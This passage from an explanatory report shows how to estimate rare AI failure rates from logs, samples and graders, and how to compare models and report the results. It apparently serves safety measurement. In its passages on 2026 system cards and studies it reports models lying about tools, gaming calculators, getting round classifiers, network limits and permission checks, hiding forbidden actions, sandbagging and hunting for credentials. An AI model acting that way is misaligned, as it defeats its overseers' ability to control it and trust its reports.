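A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half the training examples show the behaviour, the odds of a case in training are 1 to 1. If one conversation in 10,000 shows it in real traffic, the odds there are 1 to 9,999. Correcting for this difference gives odds of 9 to 9,999, so a conversation that scores 0.9 has only about a 0.09% chance of showing the behaviour.

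| Score from a classifier trained on half cases | Probability at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 5.5 in 100,000 (the invented service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% | 35% |

At the invented service, a conversation is more likely than not to be a real case only if it scores above about 0.99994. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so a team that uses them only to choose which conversations to check can skip it.

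Accuracy on a balanced test is misleading when the behaviour being measured is rare. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It would be right 94.5% of the time on a balanced test, but if 1% of images were synthetic, only about 48% of its flags would be correct.

The correction works only if the original scores are accurate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations scored near 0.9999 are harmless in the balanced mixture, the team would need to label about 30,000 such conversations and find none harmless. The correction also assumes that cases and non-cases look the same in training as in traffic and differ only in their proportions. Synthetic cases may break that assumption, and adjusting for the base rate cannot fix this. Checking a weighted sample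 of real logs at each score level is safer than relying on the formula.

Synthetic training data can work well if it resembles real data. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trained a detector of network attacks entirely on synthetic traffic. On real traffic, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, within 0.01 of the score of a detector trained on real data. Mixing real and synthetic data without controlling the proportions of attacks and harmless traffic reduced the score to 0.87.

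Natural examples seem to make better training data for deception classifiers than instructed ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of one Llama model. Those trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Those trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for classifiers trained on spontaneous cases. The difference was much larger when the classifier had to identify how the model had deceived. After training on instructed lies, it correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% after training on spontaneous ones.

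Natural training examples can be one-sided too, because the method a team uses to find the first ones may miss some kinds. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied classifiers for categories that made up about 1% of a collection of texts. They left some subgroups out of the starting examples, as a keyword search might. They then tested whether the classifier would recover the missing subgroups through active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next texts for people to label.

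On news articles, almost every method recovered the missing subgroups. On hate speech, methods that chose the texts the classifier was least sure about recovered less than random selection did, probably because a classifier can be confident but wrong about a kind of text that was absent from its training data. A method that looks for texts unlike those already labelled recovered 55% of the missing subgroups, with no significant loss in F1. These differences were not visible in the overall scores. A self-harm grader trained on explicit statements could also score well overall while missing most users who only hint at self-harm, so the team should measure recall separately for each kind of case it knows about.

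## Estimating rates too low to appear in any sample

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a prompt can get a harmless reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. Each prompt has its own probability of producing the behaviour, and the rate in traffic is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often users send each prompt.

A prompt here means everything the model reads before it replies, including earlier turns. Several recent methods estimate the failure probability even when it is far too small to show up in ordinary sampling, but they don't measure how often users send each prompt.

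### The probability behind each prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without using tricks to bypass the models' safeguards. Each model answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 times with ordinary randomness.

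| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks safe on more than 98% of these requests when it replies once to each, but sampling 10,000 replies per request produces at least one harmful reply for about three-quarters of them.

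Some of those harmful replies may be grading mistakes, because the grader judges 10,000 replies per request. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of the requests. But for Olmo-3-7B, the same grader flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of the requests. Even if all of those flags were false, its false positive rate would be about one in 50,000. If the grader makes mistakes equally often on both models, false flags can explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

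Harmless questions can also produce terrible replies. Xun and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. According to an AI grader, about one reply in 4,500 directly encouraged the user to commit suicide. A tester who asked the question 100 times would have about a 2% chance of seeing such a reply.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the model fails on a certain prompt once in 10,000 replies. Measuring that probability with a random error of 9% would take about 1.25 million ordinary replies. Importance sampling needs far fewer in the ideal case. The team draws replies from an altered model that fails much more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

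Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

probability of failure = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the total unchanged, but turns it into an average over the altered model's replies. The team can therefore draw n replies from the altered model and calculate:

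estimate = (1/n) × sum over the bad replies of p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the reply's weight, and it serves the same purpose as the sampling weights used for logs. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every bad reply that the original can.

Suppose the altered model gives bad replies 20% of the time, and each one is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. Each bad reply then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 draws, the team finds about 100 bad replies, so the estimated rate is 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000, with a random error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would find an average of 0.05 bad replies in 500 draws, and would need about 1.25 million draws, 2,500 times as many, to reach the same error.

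Real alterations don't raise the probability of every bad reply by the same factor. Suppose half of the original model's bad replies are blunt and half are subtle. The altered model gives a blunt one 20% of the time, but a subtle one only once in 10,000 replies. A blunt reply then has a weight of 1/4,000, and a subtle one 1/2. About 95% of samples of 500 replies will contain no subtle one, and their estimates will be about half the true probability. Most of the other samples will contain exactly one, which makes the estimate more than ten times the true probability.

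The team would have little warning. A sample with no subtle replies has about 100 hits with equal weights, so its random error appears to be 9% when it is actually 224%.

Xun and colleagues give a formula for this error, which in simpler notation is:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × (U/q − 1)

Here q is the share of the altered model's replies that show the behaviour. U measures how uneven the weights are, and equals 1 if every bad reply has the same weight. In the example with blunt and subtle replies, U is about 500. Reducing the error to 9% would take about 310,000 draws, so the reduction in draws compared with ordinary sampling falls from 2,500-fold to fourfold.

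Long replies tend to have uneven weights because small differences multiply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely, it makes the whole reply about 17,000 times as likely. To calculate the weights, the team needs both models' probabilities for every token, which many commercial services don't provide.

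Importance sampling doesn't remove grading mistakes either. In the example with equal weights, the altered model still gives a harmless reply 80% of the time, each with a weight of 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of these among the 500 draws would add 25 in 10,000 to the estimate, 25 times the true probability.

### How well altered models work in practice

Angell and colleagues make their altered models by steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. They compare that activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use the method only on open models.

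Two further adjustments keep the weights from becoming too uneven. One is to blend the altered model's probabilities with the original's at each token. The other is to have the altered model write only the opening of a reply and the original model write the rest. The weight stops changing after the switch because the remaining tokens are sampled with the original model's probabilities. An automatic search chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.

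With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary replies (10,000). The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. It helped most where those failures were rarest.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful reply among the 10,000, which excluded 73% of requests for Phi-4. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at five in a trillion, which is too low for any feasible amount of ordinary sampling to confirm.

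PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues published in November 2026, is a stricter test. They generated 50 million short replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 real user prompts, then chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a behaviour that a text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The behaviours' probabilities ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and the replies included many real examples to compare with those from each altered model.

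No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the real examples. Steering failed to raise the behaviour to 10% of replies in nine of the 21 tasks. It always failed on mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins, and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Steering's success depended more on which behaviour was targeted than on how rare that behaviour was.

An altered model can also show the behaviour in a different form from the original model. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model occasionally gave a fairly normal explanation that included a swear word, while one steered version produced near-gibberish with a swear word in it. Such replies have almost no weight, because the original model would hardly ever write them. The sample may then be missing the fairly normal explanations in which the original model does swear.

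Xun and colleagues estimated each probability from 960 of the altered model's replies. The best methods without training, which chose or combined written instructions, were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The best method overall fine-tuned the model on real examples of the behaviour and was typically wrong by a factor of about four. Mixing in the original model reduced the error to a factor of a little over three.

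Fine-tuning took about four million runs of the model to reach that accuracy. In the same number of runs, ordinary sampling would find about 40 cases of a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, with a random error of 16%. Ordinary sampling was the better choice for measuring the rates in this benchmark.

Most of the large errors were underestimates, as in the example with blunt and subtle replies. When an altered model was close enough to the real cases for 960 replies to be enough, the median estimate was only 7% too low. But Xun and colleagues identified those models using real examples of the behaviour, which a team would not usually have for a failure it has never seen.

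Angell and colleagues may have had better results because refusing is a general tendency that one adjustment can weaken. No obvious adjustment would have a similar effect on mentions of goblins. A developer should therefore test importance sampling on a more common version of the same failure, where ordinary sampling can check the estimate, before trusting it to estimate a rate of one in a million.

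### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues use per-prompt probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst prompts will be when a service receives far more prompts than its developer tested.

They rank the tested prompts by their probability of producing the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that the top 1/n of prompts exceed, so that Q(100) is the threshold for the top 1%. They found that these thresholds often follow a power law:

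−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

The constants b and c come from the tested prompts. Suppose the threshold is one in a million for the top 1% and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, the left-hand side falls from 6 to 4, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the last two rows of the table.

| Prompts | −log₁₀ of the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
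| Top 1% | 6 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% | 1.78 | 1.7% |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt might fail no more than about once in 10,000 replies, yet the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would be about one failure in 60 replies.

The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed version of the probabilities follows the Gumbel family, which leads to the power law. They estimate the power law's constants from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

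Using only ten prompts makes the forecast sensitive to chance. If the second threshold in the example were about a third as large, at three in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last forecast would fall to about a sixth of its value, from 1.7% to about 0.3%.

The main tests used AI-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale equalled a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than tenfold must often have missed by a factor of thousands.

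The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the tested requests. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. At 34%, they are still too common for a developer to treat the forecast as an upper bound.

Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one exact sentence containing the dangerous information, which a developer can calculate without sampling replies. However, a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the cases where the highest probability was below 50% in the test but rose above 50% in the larger set. Both teams suggest that importance sampling could supply better per-prompt probabilities for such forecasts.

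The power law could fail badly for the invented service. Only 5,500 of its 10 million conversations involve a user in distress, so 58% of random samples of 1,000 would contain no such conversations. The ten most dangerous prompts would then come from ordinary chats about recipes or spreadsheets, and a line fitted to them would not be a reliable guide to conversations with distressed users. Extrapolation works only if the most dangerous tested prompts are the same kind as the rarer ones that matter.

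### Searching through possible prompts

A team can define a probability distribution over all possible prompts and search it for dangerous ones, instead of starting from a list of prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this in a very simple setting, using models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, including one of random strings of Spanish words.

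Wu and Hilton used over 4 billion random prompts to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. The most accurate methods used importance sampling on the prompts, favouring those likely to produce the target token. This was possible because the researchers had defined the prompt distribution and could calculate every prompt's probability, which nobody can do for messages from real users.

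Some methods don't need to find even one prompt that triggers the behaviour. One splits the model's internal activity on each prompt into two parts, then recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. From 65,000 prompts, this gives over 4 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the target token. In tests, this method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it could in principle work when triggering prompts are almost impossible to find.

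Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds a prompt that triggers them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that searches the model's internal activity in stages. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, their method did better than recombination on two of the three models and about the same on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer that bias when estimating the rate of a catastrophic failure.

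*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies a staged search method called RareTrap to commercial models. RareTrap needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The paper uses it to estimate how often models write extremely long replies.

In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. RareTrap made small random changes to the prompts behind them, keeping a change only if the reply still had at least 878 tokens. In the resulting set, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens, and after another round the cutoff was 8,118. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is the product of the shares:

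0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 in 10,000

This took 3,700 replies. Ordinary sampling would have found about one case in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible answer.

Staged search works well for reply length because a reply of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. Many safety failures have no intermediate steps. For example, a model either claims to have run a search that it never ran or it doesn't, so a team would have to invent a score for how close an honest reply came to making that false claim. If the score were misleading, staged search would concentrate on the wrong prompts.

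Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four cases, and its average estimates fell within the expected range each time. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, but the two commercial models can reply differently each time, which adds randomness to the estimates for them.

### Where the prompts come from

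RareTrap generates its own prompts rather than taking them from users. It picks random points in a small model's map of its vocabulary and strings together the 40 nearest tokens, whether or not they make sense. Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in reply to each of its first 200 prompts. If it did that with users' prompts, it would be almost unusable as a chatbot. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates almost 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users see the behaviour.

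Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of estimation method. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst rewrite. Picking the worst of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, sampled 100 times each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst rewrites.

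The team therefore learns little about a topic from an accurate probability for one wording. It also has to know how users phrase their requests and how often they use each phrasing, which only logs can show. Angell and colleagues leave estimating rates on real, harmless prompts to future work.

The hypothetical service could take 1,000 prefixes from its logs, estimate the model's probability of failure on each, and average the results. How much this helps depends on why the behaviour is rare. The table shows three ways the week's 50 million user messages could produce 1,100 bad replies. It assumes the team learns each prefix's failure probability exactly.

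| Source of the 1,100 bad replies | Average number of risky messages among 1,000 prefixes | Random error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every message has a 2.2 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply | 1,000 | Almost zero |
| 110,000 messages each have a 1% chance | 2.2 | 67% |
| 1,100 messages always get a bad reply | 0.022 | 670% |

Importance sampling could replace millions of ordinary replies if every message carries the same small risk. But if a few messages always cause a failure, about 98% of samples will contain none of them and give an estimate of zero, however well the method works, so the team needs to sample more messages.

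The team can tell which situation it is in by rerunning the model on the prefixes of some confirmed failures, perhaps 100 times each. If the model nearly always fails again, the behaviour is rare because the prompts are rare. If it rarely fails again, importance sampling is worth trying. The team could also use targeted sampling to choose the prefixes.

The number of logged prompts still limits how low an upper bound can go. If a kind of request is missing from a million randomly chosen messages, it could still make up as many as three in a million by the rule of three. At that rate, a model that always failed on such requests would give 150 bad replies a week at the invented service. Estimating the other prompts' probabilities more precisely can't rule this out. Extrapolation may give a lower figure, but only by assuming that unseen requests follow the same pattern as the seen ones.

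This limit also holds only if people keep using the service in the same way. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on prompts from a changed distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. For a feature that the old logs don't cover, such as sending emails, the team would have to write its own test requests and guess how common such requests would be.

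## Comparing models over time and reporting the result

Once a developer has measured a rate, it usually wants to know whether a new model has changed it. That takes more data than measuring a single rate, because both estimates contain random error. For two rare rates p₁ and p₂, the team needs roughly:

conversations per model ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With n conversations per model, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √((p₁ + p₂)/n). At the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85.

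Suppose the invented service's new model halves the rate, from 5.5 to 2.75 in 100,000. With perfect labels, the team needs about 860,000 conversations per model to detect the change. With the grader from the earlier examples (90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity), it needs about 27 million, because random variation in the number of false flags obscures the change. If people recheck every flag and discard the false ones, the team needs about 950,000 conversations per model, with about 1,000 flags to read for each.

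| Change from 5.5 in 100,000 | Perfect labels | Grader alone | Grader, with people rechecking every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 11 | 430,000 | 6.9 million | 480,000 |
| Halves to 2.75 | 860,000 | 27 million | 950,000 |
| Falls by a fifth to 4.4 | 6.4 million | 168 million | 7.1 million |

Published samples are often too small for such comparisons. Williams and colleagues found almost the same rate of unsafe help with self-harm under GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but each rate is based on about 11 cases in 200,000 conversations. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.4 to 2.3, so the true rate could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half.

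### When the grader reacts to the new model's style

The figure of 27 million conversations per model assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes with both models. Suppose the new model writes more warmly, and the grader more often mistakes sympathy for encouragement. If its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, the flagged rate rises from about 105 to 115 in 100,000, although the model behaves no worse. A real doubling of the behaviour would raise the flagged rate by only 5 in 100,000. With that many conversations, the false increase would be about 11 standard errors, so the team would probably report it confidently.

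A much smaller shift could hide a real improvement. Halving the rate of the behaviour lowers the flagged rate by 2.5 in 100,000, so an increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.1025% would cancel out that drop. To detect that increase directly, people would have to label about 25 million harmless conversations from each model.

Having people recheck the flags removes the extra false ones, but it does not help if the new model's bad replies are subtler and the grader misses more of them. In that case, the team has to compare the grader's sensitivity on the two models, using confirmed cases from each or a weighted sample of conversations that the grader did not flag.

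### Variation from week to week

In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed between adjacent deployments, although updates to system prompts and other settings may have contributed. Some of the variation is probably sampling error. The sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations covers just over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week if spread evenly. A behaviour with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would then average 1.4 cases a week, and its measured rate could easily range from zero to double the average by chance. Even at 35 in 100,000, a weekly rate would have a random error of about a third. The researchers excluded weeks with less than half the median sample size, but the remaining weeks still have sampling error.

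Real weekly variation in the rate limits a comparison even if a team labels every conversation. Suppose the true rate at the invented service typically varies by 30% around its average from week to week, for reasons unrelated to the model. The team would need about four weeks of data for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate. This assumes that the weeks vary independently. If exam season raises the rate for a month, four consecutive weeks give little more information than one.

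### Separating the model from other changes

Like a new definition, a new grader can create an apparent trend, so a team should regrade the old logs with it. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. A model's name may not identify the version tested, since the card's scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. For its simulation of coding work, OpenAI also increased the categories of misbehaviour from six to 11, which could produce more flags for an unchanged model. It avoided this by rerunning the older model and grading both models with the same monitor.

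Regrading is possible only if the old logs still exist. *Who's in Charge?* measured its trend by applying the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. It used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. The rise described earlier was in moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. It ran from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

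The six topics with the highest rates also all became more common, which by itself would have raised the overall rate. But the rates within those topics increased as well, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole trend.

A team can remove the effect of such a shift by calculating what the new model's rate would have been with the old mix:

adjusted rate = sum over topics of (old share of traffic × new rate within the topic)

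In the earlier example, the overall rate barely moved because the new model failed distressed users less often but had many more conversations with them. If it had had only the old 5,500 such conversations a week, then at its failure rate of 3.5% it would have failed about 193 times instead of 550, an adjusted rate of 1.9 in 100,000.

Adjusting for topic does not account for changes within a topic, such as users becoming more open about their troubles. People's reasons for rating conversations may also have changed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations show the behaviour, and 800 of the others are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves those complaints, the share showing the behaviour rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number is still 50. *Who's in Charge?* mentions this possibility. It also notes that the increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude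 Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but developed gradually over several months.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems. The developer gives some users the old model and others the new one during the same weeks, with the same system prompt and product features. A news story or exam season then affects both groups about equally. Assigning users is better than assigning individual conversations, because someone who talks to both models may carry expectations from one to the other. If half the invented service's traffic goes to each model and people recheck the flags, one week provides more than enough conversations to detect a halving of the behaviour's rate. With the grader alone, it would take more than five weeks.

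Randomisation does not stop the grader from treating the two models' styles differently. It also gives real users a model that may be worse, and it cannot include a model that the company has already withdrawn. Replaying the same logged conversations with both models avoids exposing users to a possibly worse model and keeps the requests the same, but it has the weaknesses of any simulation.

### False alarms among many behaviours

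A team that tests each of 20 behaviours for a change at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeating the tests every week for a year would produce about 52 false alarms.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 behaviours, each test uses a 0.25% threshold and needs about 1.9 times as many conversations for the same power. With perfect labels, detecting a halving in a behaviour's rate at the invented service would then require about 1.6 million conversations per model.

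Applying this to the rates in Williams and colleagues changes which differences between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look real. With about 200,000 conversations for the first model and 700,000 for the second, 12 of the 20 rates differ at the 5% level, but only seven clearly pass the stricter threshold. An eighth, for false claims to be working in the background, is borderline. The seven include large increases in lying about tools, calculator hacking and encouraging emotional reliance, and a large fall in needless requests for confirmation. The increase in disallowed sexual content, from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000, passes only the 5% test. The fall in unsafe help with self-harm, from 5.1 to 3.7 per 100,000, passes neither.

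These tests account only for sampling error. Fabricated facts rose by a fifth, and the increase passes the stricter threshold because fabricated facts are common. But the GPT-5.4 conversations come from just two weeks in March 2026, and ordinary variation between weeks could easily produce a change of that size.

Checking one comparison repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests ten times as data accumulate and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. The team should either test once, at a point chosen in advance, or use a stricter threshold for each test.

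False improvements are also common when a team responds to an unusually bad result, because of regression to the mean. Suppose the invented service samples 200,000 conversations a week and finds 11 cases on average. The worst of ten weeks will have about 16 cases by chance. If the team introduces a safeguard after that week, the count will probably fall by about a third even if the safeguard does nothing.

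*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in tests of AI misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues' first test scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised them until some appeared. Suppose a researcher starts with a scenario in which a model faces shutdown, revises it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall whether or not the threat mattered, because the researcher chose revisions that produced misbehaviour with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their revisions on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. A team working with logs can use one sample to find a problem and a fresh one to measure it.

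### What a report should state

Readers need eight pieces of information to judge a rate from logs. The table shows what the invented service might report after a randomised comparison in which people rechecked every flag.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Replies that give unsafe help to someone who talks about self-harm, with the grader's full instructions attached |
| Unit | Conversations with at least one such reply |
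| Traffic included | Personal accounts in one week, without temporary chats or users who opted out |
| Selection method | Users assigned to a model at random, then a uniform sample of each group's conversations |
| Raw counts | Old model: 47 confirmed cases in 950,000. New model: 24 in 950,000 |
| Grader errors | Sensitivity 90% (82% to 95%), from 100 planted cases and assumed equal for both models. People rechecked all flags |
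| Estimates and intervals | Old model: 5.5 in 100,000 (4.0 to 7.3). New model: 2.8 (1.8 to 4.2). Fall of 49% (17% to 69%) |
| Smallest detectable rate | 0.35 in 100,000, for a 95% chance of at least one confirmed case |

The intervals for the two models' rates overlap slightly, but the interval for the fall excludes zero. Checking whether separate intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference, so a report that compares models should give an interval for the change itself. The intervals for the two rates leave out the uncertainty in sensitivity, but this uncertainty doesn't affect the percentage fall if the grader is equally sensitive to both models' failures.

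A relative change is usually more informative than a difference in percentage points. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%, though both are four points. When a behaviour is rare, the difference in percentage points is tiny even if the number of affected users has doubled.

Raw counts are probably the most valuable item on the list and among the easiest to provide. With the counts and sample sizes, readers can calculate the intervals themselves, see whether a trend depends on only a few cases, and combine results from several reports.

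### Three kinds of claim in 2026 reports

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol meets much of this standard. The unit is the final turn of a coding task, and the tasks are past ones by OpenAI employees that used at least one tool and that OpenAI could reconstruct. Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. If we treat the counts given earlier (34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol) as independent, the 95% interval for the decrease from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%.

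The evidence therefore supports a real decrease in flags. Misbehaviour may have fallen by less, because Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's and the grader may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the grader would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions would be visible without the reasoning, so missed misbehaviour could explain part of the decrease, but probably not all of it.

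In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised a test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

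Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the highest level. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks per model is still consistent with a true rate as high as 5.5 in 100,000 tasks, even with a perfect grader.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It called this rate comparable to Claude Mythos 5's. Anthropic may have counts that support the comparison, but the upper limit alone doesn't, because two rates below 0.01% could be 9 and 0.1 in 100,000, a 90-fold difference.

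The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same limit for Mythos 5.1, for behaviour that includes working around broken permission checks and starting other agents with those checks disabled. The shared limit does not show that the three models are equally safe. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview tried to hide forbidden actions in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, according to Anthropic's findings as quoted in the online post *claude mythos preview system card*. That limit is ten times lower, but it applies to a different behaviour, so it does not show that Mythos 5.1 is worse than those early versions.

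The rate also depends on whether the unit is a completion or a session, because a long coding session can contain hundreds of completions. If a behaviour occurred in one completion in 10,000 and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain it.

The same summary says that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. A reader needs the number of completions to calculate the rule-of-three limit, and the monitor's sensitivity to correct that limit for missed cases.

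With a million completions, the limit would be 0.6 in 100,000 if the monitor caught half of all cases, and 6 in 100,000 if it caught one in twenty. The monitor's sensitivity is likely to differ between the three behaviours. Overtly malicious actions are fairly easy to recognise, but deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) can look like an honest failure. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. The result is therefore better evidence against open malice than against sandbagging.

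*Who's in Charge?* treats a similar result more cautiously. In a sample of about 1.5 million conversations, it found no signs that users had actually made value judgements at odds with their own values. With perfect detection, this would put the rate below 0.2 in 100,000. But the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. If one affected user in 100 did that, the limit would be 20 in 100,000. The paper states that finding no cases is not evidence that there were none.
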